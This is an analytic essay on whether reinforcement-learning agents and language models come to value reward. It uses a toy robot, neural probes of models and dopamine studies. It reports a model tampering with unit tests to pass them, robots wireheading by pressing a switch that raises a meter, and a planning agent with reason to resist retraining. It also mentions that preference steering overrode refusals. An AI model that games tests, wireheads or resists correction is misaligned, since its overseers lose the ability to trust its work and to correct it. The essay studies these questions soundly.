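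Byrnes's account is partly true by definition. He uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both, and he treats it as almost a tautology that the brain picks the more desirable plan. If someone says he didn't want to exercise but did it anyway, Byrnes thinks he must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds, would count as wanting the radios on. So Byrnes gives no argument that the value function is a desire in a stricter sense. But his claim about what the agent desires doesn't depend on this loose definition, because the value function's scores attach to concepts in the agent's model, and reward is at most one concept among many.

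### Why the signal may get little credit

Wireheading is acting to raise the reward signal itself instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, wanting only more reward. He thinks almost all humans have at most the weak drive, and he expects the same of agents that learn the way he describes, because of how credit assignment works.

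Timing is one reason an agent might not come to want reward. If credit goes mainly to whatever comes slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives too late to get much of it. Byrnes also suspects a bias towards simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas, although he says he is still confused about how this works in the brain. That bias would make an agent less likely to value a concept like "certain neural signals in my brain". It wouldn't stop a robot with a camera pointed at its reward meter from valuing the reading, since a number on a dial is a very simple sensory input.

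He calls his most interesting reason "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same rewards. But she already predicts those rewards correctly, so there is no prediction error, and her concept of those signals gets no credit. Psychologists call this effect blocking in animals.

It is easy to reproduce at the fork. The critic's score for an outcome is the charge times one weight plus the meter's reading times another. Both weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.5. For the first three trips to the left pad the robot can't see the meter, so only the weight on charge changes, rising to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Then the engineer gives the robot a camera. On the next trip the error is 0.125, and the learning rule adds half of it to each weight, which leaves 0.9375 on charge and 0.0625 on the reading.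 The prediction is now exactly 1, so learning stops. If the robot had been able to see the meter from the start, both weights would have gone to 0.5 on the first trip and stayed there.

Both robots predict every reward perfectly on both pads. More experience of the pads can't reveal a difference between the two critics or make either more like the other, because the charge and the reading are equal in every outcome the robots have met.

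### A switch by the pad

Now the engineer installs a switch beside the left pad. Pressing it makes the meter read 10 but gives no charge. At the bell, the robot can roll onto the pad as usual or press the switch, and either action ends the run.

| How the robot chooses at the bell | Score for the pad | Score for the switch | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values, switch never tried | 1 | 0 | Goes to the pad |
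| Cached values, after one accidental press | 1 | 5 | Presses the switch |
| Plans, scores outcomes with its present critic (weights 0.9375 and 0.0625) | 1 | 0.625 | Goes to the pad |
| Plans, scores outcomes with its present critic (weights 0.5 and 0.5) | 1 | 5 | Presses the switch |
| Plans, with an accurate model of the meter, for the highest reading | 1 | 10 | Presses the switch |

The robot with cached values ignores the switch because its stored value for pressing it is still the initial 0. If the robot picks at random a tenth of the time, it will press the switch on about one in twenty visits to the bell. The first press earns a reward of 10, which raises the stored value from 0 to 5, and from then on the robot presses the switch whenever it can.

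The robot has only learned a high value for pressing the switch, though its behavior looks like wireheading. Suppose it watches the engineer cut the wire from the switch to the meter. It presses three more times, and the stored value falls to 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625 before the robot goes back to the pad. A robot that was pressing to get the reading would have stopped when it saw the wire cut.

A robot that plans with an accurate model of the meter doesn't have to press the switch by accident to learn what it does. It predicts that the switch will produce a reading of 10 and the pad a reading of 1, so it presses the switch on its first visit. If the engineer cuts the wire, it predicts that the switch will produce a reading of 0 and goes straight to the pad. This robot passes a devaluation test on the reading itself, and it is hard to say what more it would need for the reading to count as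 what it wants.

The planner that scores outcomes with its present critic can know exactly the same facts. Its model tells it that the switch makes the meter read 10 and delivers no charge. But it gives that outcome 10 × 0.0625 = 0.625, so it goes to the pad. As a forecast of reward, 0.625 is badly wrong, and the robot has the information that shows it is wrong. If the score were a belief about reward, that information ought to correct it. The robot acts on the score anyway, which is good evidence that the score works as a desire, mainly for charge. (One could still say that the robot has two beliefs about the reward and has failed to connect them. But on that description, its choices depend on the belief that it has every reason to give up.)

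Whether the robot presses the switch depends on how much credit the reading happened to get. If the weight on the reading is k and the weight on charge is 1 − k, the pad scores 1 and the switch scores 10k, so the robot presses whenever k is above 0.1. It would press even if the weight on charge were eight times the weight on the reading. It would also press if it had got its camera after two trips instead of three, since the weights would then be 0.875 on charge and 0.125 on the reading. A weak wireheading drive can therefore produce the same behaviour as a strong one if the switch raises the reading enough, at least when the score keeps rising in proportion to the reading. A critic whose scores levelled off beyond the range of readings in its training would be safer.

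Byrnes hopes that this trade-off leaves room for precautions, such as making an agent conservative, or finding the reward signal in its model of the world and fixing the signal's desirability at neutral. He still thinks controlling a robot with a literal reward button is a bad idea, though he says the robot "might or might not want to" grab the button.

### Judging the future by today's standards

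One of the two planners judges a possible future by the reward signal it predicts there. The other judges it by its current critic, even if someone in that future has tampered with the signal or the critic. AI safety researchers call the second type an "observation-utility agent" because it applies a utility function directly to what it expects to observe, whereas a reward maximiser tries to get high values out of whatever process produces its reward.

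A better-informed reward maximiser finds the switch more attractive because it will discover more ways of getting a reading of 10. An agent that judges by its present standard gains nothing from tampering in itself. It can still want to wirehead if that standard favours the reading, as the robot with equal weights does, but its design does not push it to do so.

Byrnes illustrates the present standard with two examples from his own life. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed. He would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children, because he judges that future by the love he has now, even though he would no longer be upset once it had happened.

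The same feature makes such an agent hard to correct. Suppose the engineer decides that the left pad is bad for the battery and plans to retrain the robot to go right. A robot that scores this plan with its present critic expects 0.5 of charge per run instead of 1, so it has a reason to avoid the retraining. Byrnes expects DEDRA to sabotage the demon as soon as she can, unless the demon's edits have made her like being edited, which he thinks would be hard to arrange.

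The present critic can also change with the robot's experience. If the planner that prefers the pad hits the switch by accident, the reward exceeds the critic's score by 10 − 0.625 = 9.375. The charge was 0, so the whole correction goes to the weight on the reading, and the robot then wants readings. A planner that foresaw this would have a reason to avoid the switch.

### Turner's claim

Alex Turner (2022) argues more broadly in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will probably not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, whether or not it represents reward explicitly. The robot that predicts the meter fits this definition. The robot with cached values also fits it once it has pressed the switch, as long as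 the wire stays connected.

Turner's reason resembles Byrnes's. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in the can, this strengthens computations about trash. When the robot later works out that the button does the strengthening, it has never acted for the sake of the button, so it has no motive to press it. It may even have a motive not to, since a robot that cares about trash can predict that pressing the button would make it stop caring about trash. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. He does expect a weaker desire for reward, and he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one.

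Turner's post bears on critics less directly than its title suggests. In 2023 he added a note that it concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, in which reward adjusts the policy itself. An agent trained that way may not consult a critic when it acts, or may never have had one. He has said he thinks the main lessons carry over to agents that plan, but the post doesn't work this out.

Turner's passage on value iteration does apply directly. The method sweeps through a table of value estimates and passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. Given enough sweeps, the table is accurate and the agent gets the largest return available. If an enormously rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value spreads back until the agent sets off to get it. The theorems that guarantee this result assume that the method covers every state and action. Turner replies that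 a real agent that tried every action would soon die, so real agents won't explore that way and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Whether the robot with cached values learns to press the switch at the fork depends on whether it ever presses it by chance. Turner accepts this implication for early training and advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand what pressing it would do.

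*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply from 2023, accepts his claims but narrows them to the claim that running a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily give a system that acts to maximise the reward function. This version is easier to defend. It is enough to show that we can't infer that an agent wants reward just because it was trained with reward, but it doesn't predict what trained agents usually want.

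The best argument on the other side is that training keeps whatever gets the most reward, and no agent gets more reward than one that aims at it. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that care about passing on genes. He adds that where reward always accompanies reaching a goal, selecting for one also selects for the other. His critics reply that reward and the task almost never match exactly. Suppose the meter on the right pad is faulty and reads 1.2 for a charge of 0.5. A robot that seeks the highest reading now collects 1.2 a run and a robot that seeks charge collects 1, so training favours the first robot. Faults like this are common when the reward is a person's judgement.

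This does push the robot towards wanting reward, but training can solve the problem in other ways. For example, the learning rule could leave the robot wanting charge and add a liking for the right pad. That exception works as well as a general interest in meter readings if only one meter is faulty, but if there were a thousand faults of different kinds, the general interest would be much simpler to learn. So the more varied the errors in an agent's reward, and the better the agent is at predicting them, the less safe it is to assume that it will end up wanting something other than reward.

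### Planners and board games

A commenter on Byrnes's post agreed that reinforcement learning agents don't necessarily plan to maximise future reward, but pointed out that planning agents can be designed to do so. Turner accepts this too and gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI in full.

People disagree more about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Like AlphaGo, it combines search with a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Those who say that it optimises for reward treat the network as a store of earlier search results. With enough search, the program reaches the ends of games, where the rules settle who won, and mistakes in the network's estimates stop mattering. When ahead, programs in this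 family will give up pieces or territory to make the win more certain, which suggests that they optimise for winning itself rather than for something that usually accompanies it.

The opposing view is that the program pursues high estimates, because search in a real game rarely reaches the end and so the network scores most of the positions that decide a move. Those estimates may reflect something that merely tended to come before wins.

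How much the network matters depends on the depth of the search, as it did for the robots that looked one or two steps ahead. But neither side's evidence bears much on wireheading, because AlphaZero works out who has won by applying the rules inside its own search. Rigging a scoreboard in the room would not affect that search. AlphaZero's designers wrote the reward function for the end of a game into the planner, and in a board game that function is the same as the task. The robot with the meter has to predict a signal that comes from outside, and that signal can differ from the task.

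Training can also produce an agent that tracks reward without a built-in planner. Suppose the engineer swaps the two pads every so often. A simple network that has learned to go left keeps going left after a swap if its weights are frozen. A recurrent network, which carries information from one trip to the next, can do better if it receives the recent meter readings as an input. Trained through many swaps, it learns to change sides after a few low readings, and it keeps doing so with its weights frozen. This doesn't require a component called a critic. The network responds to the reading rather than the charge, so a faulty meter would mislead it. In that respect it follows reward more closely than the planner with its weight on charge.

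### Reward as a measure of success

One compromise separates two senses of "goal". A target state is something an agent acts to bring about, such as being on the left pad. A success metric is the quantity that determines which states become targets. On this view, reward is a success metric and usually not a target state, so Turner is right that agents don't generally pursue reward itself, but it is wrong to treat reward as only an influence that shapes them.

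The argument for keeping the metric is based on agents that never stop learning. If a third path opens at the fork, trying it means giving up a return of 0.9 on this run for a chance to find a better path for all later runs. To decide whether that is worthwhile, the agent has to compare the known path and the possible discovery on one scale, and a list of target states doesn't provide one.

That is a good argument that such a learner must represent a quantity like expected reward. It is less clear that the quantity has to be reward rather than the agent's own present scores. The planner with its weight on charge could do the sum in units of charge, and many learners never do the sum, like the robot that acts at random a tenth of the time. The compromise also implies that an agent loses its success metric when its designers freeze it. The frozen robot at the fork would then have a target but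 nothing that made it a target, which is close to saying that it wants to go left.

### Coins and unit tests

In the best-known experiment on whether agents follow reward or something that came with it, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles competently. They had learned a goal that matched the reward only while the coin was at the end.

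These were actor–critic agents, and the running shows only what the actor had learned. The critic could have tied its high estimates to the coin, the wall at the end of the level, or both, and finding out which requires reading its estimates with the coin and the wall in different places. The answer matters if learning continues. If the critic had tied them to the coin, its estimate would drop when the agent ran past the coin, and the negative error would immediately start to retrain the actor, whereas if it had tied them to the wall, its estimates would stay high until the missing reward corrected them.

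By 2025 the debate had moved to language models that cheat on coding tasks. In a comment on Turner's 2022 essay, clarifying his earlier review of it, Olli Järviniemi cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tampered with unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. He calls this a real example of reward-seeking, though he is unsure how deep or strategic such behaviour will turn out to be. Turner disagrees in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He says he drafted a post conceding that his predictions had been partly wrong before he remembered that they weren't about this behaviour. He argues that exploiting the wording of a task is specification gaming, and that it looks like evidence that models want reward only because people call it "reward hacking".

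He is right that the cheating alone doesn't show that the model wants reward. A model that wanted the tests to pass would tamper with them, and so would a model that wanted the reward it expected for passing. But the cheating doesn't favour his view either, and a model that wanted to write working code would not have tampered with the tests.

A commenter on the same post suggests drawing the chain of causes that leads to reward and asking which link the agent's planning is aimed at. At the fork, the robot rolls onto the pad, charge flows, the meter shows a reading, and a wire carries that number to the training process, which changes the robot's weights. A robot aimed at the charge would leave the switch alone, while one aimed at the reading would press it. A robot aimed at the number that reaches the training process would also press it, unless it found that it could send a larger number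 down the wire itself. The switch breaks the chain between the charge and the reading, so it can't distinguish the last two robots. To do that, an experimenter would have to break the chain again at the wire.

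## Value estimates inside language models

A language model that tampers with its unit tests may or may not contain an estimate of the reward it expects, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out. The critic that helped to train the model is seldom part of the version people use, so researchers usually have to look for an estimate elsewhere in the model.

### What becomes of the critic

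A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For reinforcement learning, engineers treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The reward usually comes once, at the end, from a program that checks the answer or a network that scores the finished text.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method for years, is an actor–critic method. The language model is the actor. The critic is a second network that estimates the expected return from each unfinished text, and it is typically about the same size as the language model, according to *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose the model solves a maths problem half the time, so an accurate critic estimates 0.5 from the question alone. If the first line of working raises the estimate to 0.8, the prediction error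 is 0.3, ignoring discounting. Training then makes that line more likely before anyone has checked the answer.

As the language model improves, the critic's forecasts go out of date. Engineers have to keep training the critic to predict reward under the new policy, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out. After training, according to Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) in *Don't throw away your value model!*, most developers deploy only the language model, and many never save the critic.

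Many recent training runs have no critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one scores −1. If all four are right, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing, just as it would from a critic that had correctly predicted a reward of 1.

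The average replaces the critic's estimate at the question, but it summarises rewards already received, and the method has no estimate for a half-finished answer. Every token in an answer typically gets the same score, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes. Training therefore reinforces a mistake as strongly as its later correction. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, says this makes it extremely difficult to credit particular tokens.

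In return, engineers save close to half of the memory a run needs, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), which adds that DeepSeek gave up no performance. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, and *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls GRPO the most popular reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning tasks. These accounts are good evidence about published methods but weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, because companies don't always say how they trained them.

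### Putting the critic back to work

Liu and colleagues kept the critic after PPO training and used it to help generate text. Their program searches ahead before choosing each token, much as AlphaGo does before each move. In the sentiment experiments, it ran 50 simulations per token. In each simulation, the program follows a continuation that the language model gives high probability or that has scored well so far, until it reaches a partial text it has not tried. The critic scores that text, and the program passes the score back to the steps that led there. After the simulations, the program favours the token it has visited most.

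In one example, the task is to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive way. The language model's most likely next word is "bad", which leads to a negative sentence. After the search, the most likely word is "person", and the sentence ends positively.

| Task | Measure | Language model alone | With the critic and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a negative prompt positive | Texts with the right sentiment | 52% | 87% |
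| Turn a positive prompt negative | Texts with the right sentiment | 65% | 91% |
| Avoid toxic text | Worst toxicity score in 25 tries, averaged over prompts | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| State facts that help another model answer questions | That model's accuracy | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Give helpful and harmless replies | Average reward | 1.718 | 1.753 |

The gains are large for sentiment and toxicity and small for the other two tasks. People who compared the sentiment texts more often judged the search's version closer to the requested sentiment, but they more often judged the plain model's version on topic. With 50 simulations per token, the search is 100 times slower than ordinary generation by a naive estimate, although the program can reuse part of each search for the next token.

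The critic did not help when the program used it in simpler ways. When the program wrote 50 complete texts and let the critic pick one, 51% of the positive texts and 66% of the negative ones had the right sentiment, about the same as without a critic. On the chat task, choosing each token by the critic's score without searching ahead cut the average reward from 1.718 to 0.895. Replacing the critic with the network that scores finished texts also lowered the average reward, to 1.700. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the critic's training, which taught it to judge unfinished text written by this particular language model.

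Liu and colleagues also had a problem with the overall level of the critic's values. Standard search programs start each untried step at a value of 0. The critic's values could run into the tens, so untried steps looked poor by comparison and the program almost stopped exploring. Liu and colleagues fixed this by starting each untried step at the critic's estimate for the text before it.

The critic and the language model did not change between training and search. In training, the critic's estimate was used only to update the language model. In search, it helped determine which words the program wrote, as the Critterbot's light-seeking demon steered the robot once the experimenters gave it control. Raising the critic's score for a continuation would make the program more likely to write it, so the estimate passes the use test in the combined system, but this is not evidence about the language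 model on its own.

### Reading a forecast from the model itself

A released model could still have its own estimate of how well it is doing, spread through the network that writes the text. One reason to expect this comes from an idealised case, in which the best policy and the best values are related by

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here τ sets how random the policy is. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) take this as a hint that a capable policy may implicitly contain information about value.

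This is only a hint. At the fork, with τ = 0.45, the formula gives log-odds of (0.9 − 0.45)/0.45 = 1 in favour of the left, or a 73% chance of going left. Adding 10 to both action values would not change that chance, so a network could choose well without forecasting the total.

Xu and colleagues therefore looked for the forecast with a probe, a small separate network that reads a model's internal activations. They used temporal-difference learning to train it to predict whether the model would get a question right. The probe did about as well after they removed most of its inputs, leaving fewer than 1% of the model's neurons, which they call value neurons.

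Before the model starts to answer, the probe does modestly better than chance at predicting whether the answer will be right. Across four models and two sets of questions, the probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure uses the number of neurons that worked best. Ranking by question length alone gave 62%, and on the smallest model it did better than the probe. By the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

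The evidence so far shows only that a researcher can read a forecast from the model, and an outsider could also form one by reading the same answers. To test whether the model uses its forecast, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned maths by reinforcement learning. The model normally solved 75.2% of 500 maths problems. With those neurons zeroed, it solved 20.3% on average across four layers, and only 1.2% in one layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. In a test on one layer, accuracy fell by between 16 and 40 points on three sets of reasoning questions, but rose by 3.6 points on one set of factual questions and fell by 3.0 on another.

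These large effects show that the neurons matter, but not that the forecast does, because one neuron can carry several kinds of information. A model that had lost only its estimate of whether it was on the right track might waste effort or stop too soon, whereas a fall to 1.2% looks more like general damage. Removing neurons picked by a standard method for finding influential parts of a network also lowered performance by 27 points in one layer, though by little in most others. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and warn that the value neurons may overlap with those that simply have large activations. Their main experiments only remove the signal, whereas the use test would require raising it for one line of reasoning and checking whether the model then prefers that line.

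They also trained a probe to predict the change in expected success from one paragraph to the next. They estimated expected success by having the model finish the answer many times from each point. This change is a prediction error, and they call the neurons that carry it dopamine neurons. One such neuron peaked when the model found a key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped when the model made a logical error in one it had seemed likely to solve. The forecast therefore responds to how the work is going, even though the model's weights no longer change.

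Xu and colleagues then used a method similar to Liu and colleagues', but with a signal from inside the model instead of a saved critic. The model wrote four versions of each next paragraph, and a program kept the one with the highest predicted improvement. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of the problems this way, compared with 66.1% when the program picked at random and 67.3% when it used the models' own stated estimates of being correct. The signal is therefore useful for choosing between paragraphs, but a program outside the model makes the choice.

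### Prediction errors without training on reward

A model can develop signals like these without reinforcement learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. The model played a small text game in which it chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose left or right again and got a reward. The prompt told it to maximise reward and contained a record of its earlier games. Its weights never changed, so anything it learned came from reading that record.

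Llama often found the best route, and a Q-learning model described its choices better than one based only on the next reward. Demircan and colleagues broke its activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites dense activity as a list in which few entries are active at once. One feature about halfway through the network had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's prediction error, and its activity jumped when they changed the rewards partway through a game. When they set this feature to zero, Llama did worse and behaved less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature least related to the error had no such effect. Forcing the error-tracking feature to a strongly negative value weakened the later signals that tracked action values.

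This is better evidence of use than a drop in maths scores, since removing one feature changed the choices in the way that the theory predicts. It still doesn't show that Llama wants reward. The instruction to maximise it came from the prompt, and the rewards were words that Llama could read. (Butlin contrasts this with ordinary model-free training, where the reward arrives after the network has finished processing an input and only changes its weights.)

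Two further experiments make it harder to treat the signal as a desire. In one, Llama was given the moves of a separate Q-learning agent on a five-by-five grid and predicted the agent's next moves. Features in Llama tracked the agent's action values and prediction errors, and removing four of the error features made Llama's predictions worse. The values were the agent's, and Llama represented them in order to predict what the agent would do.

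The other experiment had no rewards. Llama read a random walk around a network of named points and predicted the next name. Its activations matched Dayan's successor representation, which describes each point by the points likely to follow it, more closely than they matched a table of which points directly follow which. Removing the feature most like a prediction error cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

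### A direction for liking a task

The best evidence that a value-like state in a language model drives its choices comes from a study of task preferences, not reward. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave two models pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let each model choose which to do. From many such choices they calculated a score for each task, with higher scores for tasks the model tended to choose. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict a task's score from the model's activations after it read that task alone.

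The probe's predictions on unseen tasks correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Gilg and colleagues also tested it on whole topics left out of its training, to check whether it had just learned that the models pick maths over harmful requests. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87, and both probes outperformed one that processed the same tasks with a separate text-processing model.

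They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", tasks about cheese scored higher on the probe, and the changes in score closely followed the changes in the model's choices. With no special prompt, Gemma's probe scored a harmless task well above a harmful one on the same subject, but the order reversed when the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The separate text-processing model still scored the harmless task higher, so the different wording of the prompt does not explain the reversal alone.

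Then they applied the use test. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added the probe's direction to its activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and it chose that same task about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe's direction still shifted Gemma's choices when one of the tasks was harmful, and in a separate test it overrode the model's refusals of harmful requests.

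This result is much clearer than the one from removing neurons, because raising the estimate for one option made the model pick that option. The same method produced no such shift in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. The probe may have read a state that Qwen doesn't use to choose, or the researchers may have altered that state in the wrong way. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the reason may be Qwen's architecture, in which different inputs activate different parts of the network.

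Related work at Anthropic looked for emotions instead of preferences. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 across stories about different emotions, found 171 directions that correspond to emotion concepts, and showed that these affect what the model writes. Butlin lists task choice and error detection among the effects of such states.

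### Whose preferences these are

Butlin reads these states as "more an effect of persona modelling than RL post-training". Before a language model is trained as an assistant, it learns to continue text by all sorts of people, and doing that well requires inferring what they like. On this view, the assistant is another character whose preferences the model infers.

Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict the ordinary assistant's preferences, then applied it to other characters that Gemma played. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. That is a weak prediction, but a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have given a negative correlation. Steering along the probe's direction also changed the choices of all six characters tested. In open-ended writing, it seemed to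 make the evil character more evil, while the ordinary assistant became no more evil. The direction seems to represent whatever the current character favours.

An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, compared Gemma before and after its training as an assistant. On topics left out of the probe's training, the probe reached a correlation of 0.63 on the original model and 0.82 on the assistant, versus 0.35 for a simple encoding of the text. Much of the signal was therefore present before any reinforcement learning. The write-up suggests that either the original model already represents what the character it is playing values, or it has only descriptive features that correlate with being valued, such as "this leads to food", and later training turns them into something that guides choice.

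The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because training an assistant also includes imitating good answers. The largest improvements were on topics that developers work on hard, such as harmful requests, maths and coding, so later training clearly has some effect. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes the way an assistant's character emerges from this training as only partly understood. Characters also don't share everything. When developers trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of just telling it to play one, the probe didn't carry over in either direction.

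If the state comes from persona modelling, it can still be called a belief. It would be Gemma's estimate of what this character would choose, and "you adore cheese" would be new evidence about the character. Similarly, a novelist can work out what her villain would do next without wanting him to do it. But the novelist's own wishes decide whether she writes the scene. No such separate wishes have been found in Gemma so far, and changing the estimate changes which task Gemma does.

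The correction test also gives some support to the desire reading. The prompt didn't correct an error about the cheese task. The task stayed the same, and its score rose because the character now liked cheese, just as the worth of a left turn at the fork fell when the weight on noise went from 0 to −1. An accurate forecast of success wouldn't change for that reason, since liking cheese doesn't make a sum about cheese easier. On either reading, the state favours a task. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to choices, and their experiments don't show that the model expects reward for a task it prefers.

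### Following a score and trying to raise it

Gemma picks the task with the higher score, but that doesn't mean it is trying to get a high score, as a robot would be if it pressed a button that wrote 100 into its critic.

Of the systems here, Liu and colleagues' search program comes closest to that robot. It looks ahead for text that the critic will score highly, whether or not the text deserves the score. But the engineers built the program to do this, and the language model inside it only proposes words. In the experiments on Llama and Gemma, and in those on value neurons, the researchers changed the signal and the model responded, but the model had no way to change the signal itself.

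A test would need to let the model choose whether to receive the boost. Researchers could offer Gemma two equally attractive tasks, apply a boost along the preference direction only after it chose a particular one, and let it try both several times with a record in its prompt. If it came to choose the boosted task, they would have to check that the boost hadn't simply made that task look better in the record. They could remove the boost and tell the model. It should lose interest at once if it had wanted the boost, but keep choosing the task if it had come to like the task itself.

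## What dopamine shows about predicting and wanting

Neuroscientists were debating whether a learned value predicts or motivates long before anyone looked for one in a language model. Most of the debate concerns dopamine, a chemical that neurons deep in the brain release. The firing of these neurons closely matches the prediction error that trains a critic, which suggests that dopamine helps animals learn to predict reward. But dopamine also affects how hard animals work for rewards and how strongly rewards attract them, which suggests that it plays a part in wanting.

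### From the juice to the light

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired just after the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fell below their resting rate when the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing else happened then that could have caused it.

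The critic's prediction error follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1, and ignore discounting.

| Event | Reward | Estimate afterwards | Estimate before | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The estimate before the light stays at 0 because the monkey can't tell when the light will come on. In the model, if a second light always came between the first one and the juice, the burst would move to the first light, and leaving out the second would cause a dip when it was due.

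Schultz and colleagues had to give their model a way to track time so that it would get the timing of the dip right. The model has a separate weight for each moment after the light, so it can predict juice at one moment and not at another. They chose this method for convenience, since almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a cue over time.

The match between firing and error doesn't prove that the firing causes learning. Later experimenters tested this with blocking, where a cue that already predicts a reward keeps an animal from learning to associate a second cue with it. They used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons as the reward arrived, which created an artificial positive error. The rats then sought the reward more when the second cue appeared, and the effect lasted.

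Individual dopamine neurons fit the theory less well than the averages do. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, only 13 of 44 reward-responsive neurons in normal rats changed their firing significantly when outcomes were better than expected, and only 7 did when outcomes were worse, though the group as a whole shifted in the predicted directions. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* notes that dopamine neurons in monkeys kept responding to a reward the monkeys should have learned to predict.

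### What the error signal leaves out

The prediction error differs from both the reward and the value. When a trained monkey drinks its juice, its dopamine neurons fire at their resting rate, just as the robot at the fork, once it has learned its route, collects a reward of 1 with an error of 0. Between the light and the juice, the monkey's estimate of value is at its highest, but the error is 0. Dopamine neurons can therefore fire at their resting rate whether the animal expects nothing or confidently expects a large reward.

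The signal also doesn't identify the reward, since the neurons respond the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues warn that an animal learning from this signal alone might approach food when it was thirsty, and they suppose that other parts of the brain track which reward is which. A desire for juice is for juice in particular, so a burst that would be the same for apple can't be the whole desire.

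If dopamine only trains other parts of the brain, it resembles the critic's error in an actor–critic agent, which changes what the agent will do next time. Schultz and colleagues propose that dopamine could also guide the current choice. They simulated a creature in an arena with blue, green and red blocks, where blue held the most reward and red the least. With experience, the creature learned a weight for each colour. When it looked from one place to another, its error signal immediately reflected the difference between their values, and it could move in a direction that made the signal positive. If blue were worth 0.9 and red 0.3, looking from red to blue would give a signal of 0.6, and looking back would give −0.6.

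Raising the value of red would make this creature go to the red block, so its values pass the use test. The error signal only carries the comparison between those values. Much of the disagreement among neuroscientists is about whether real dopamine works like this or only drives learning.

### "Wanting" without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, hold that dopamine gives rewards and their cues incentive salience, which makes an animal notice them, approach them and work for them. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from the considered wanting that someone might explain by giving reasons. They think this is dopamine's main job, rather than pleasure or teaching. They reached this conclusion in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), which reviewed the evidence and added a new study of how animals respond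 to reward after losing their dopamine.

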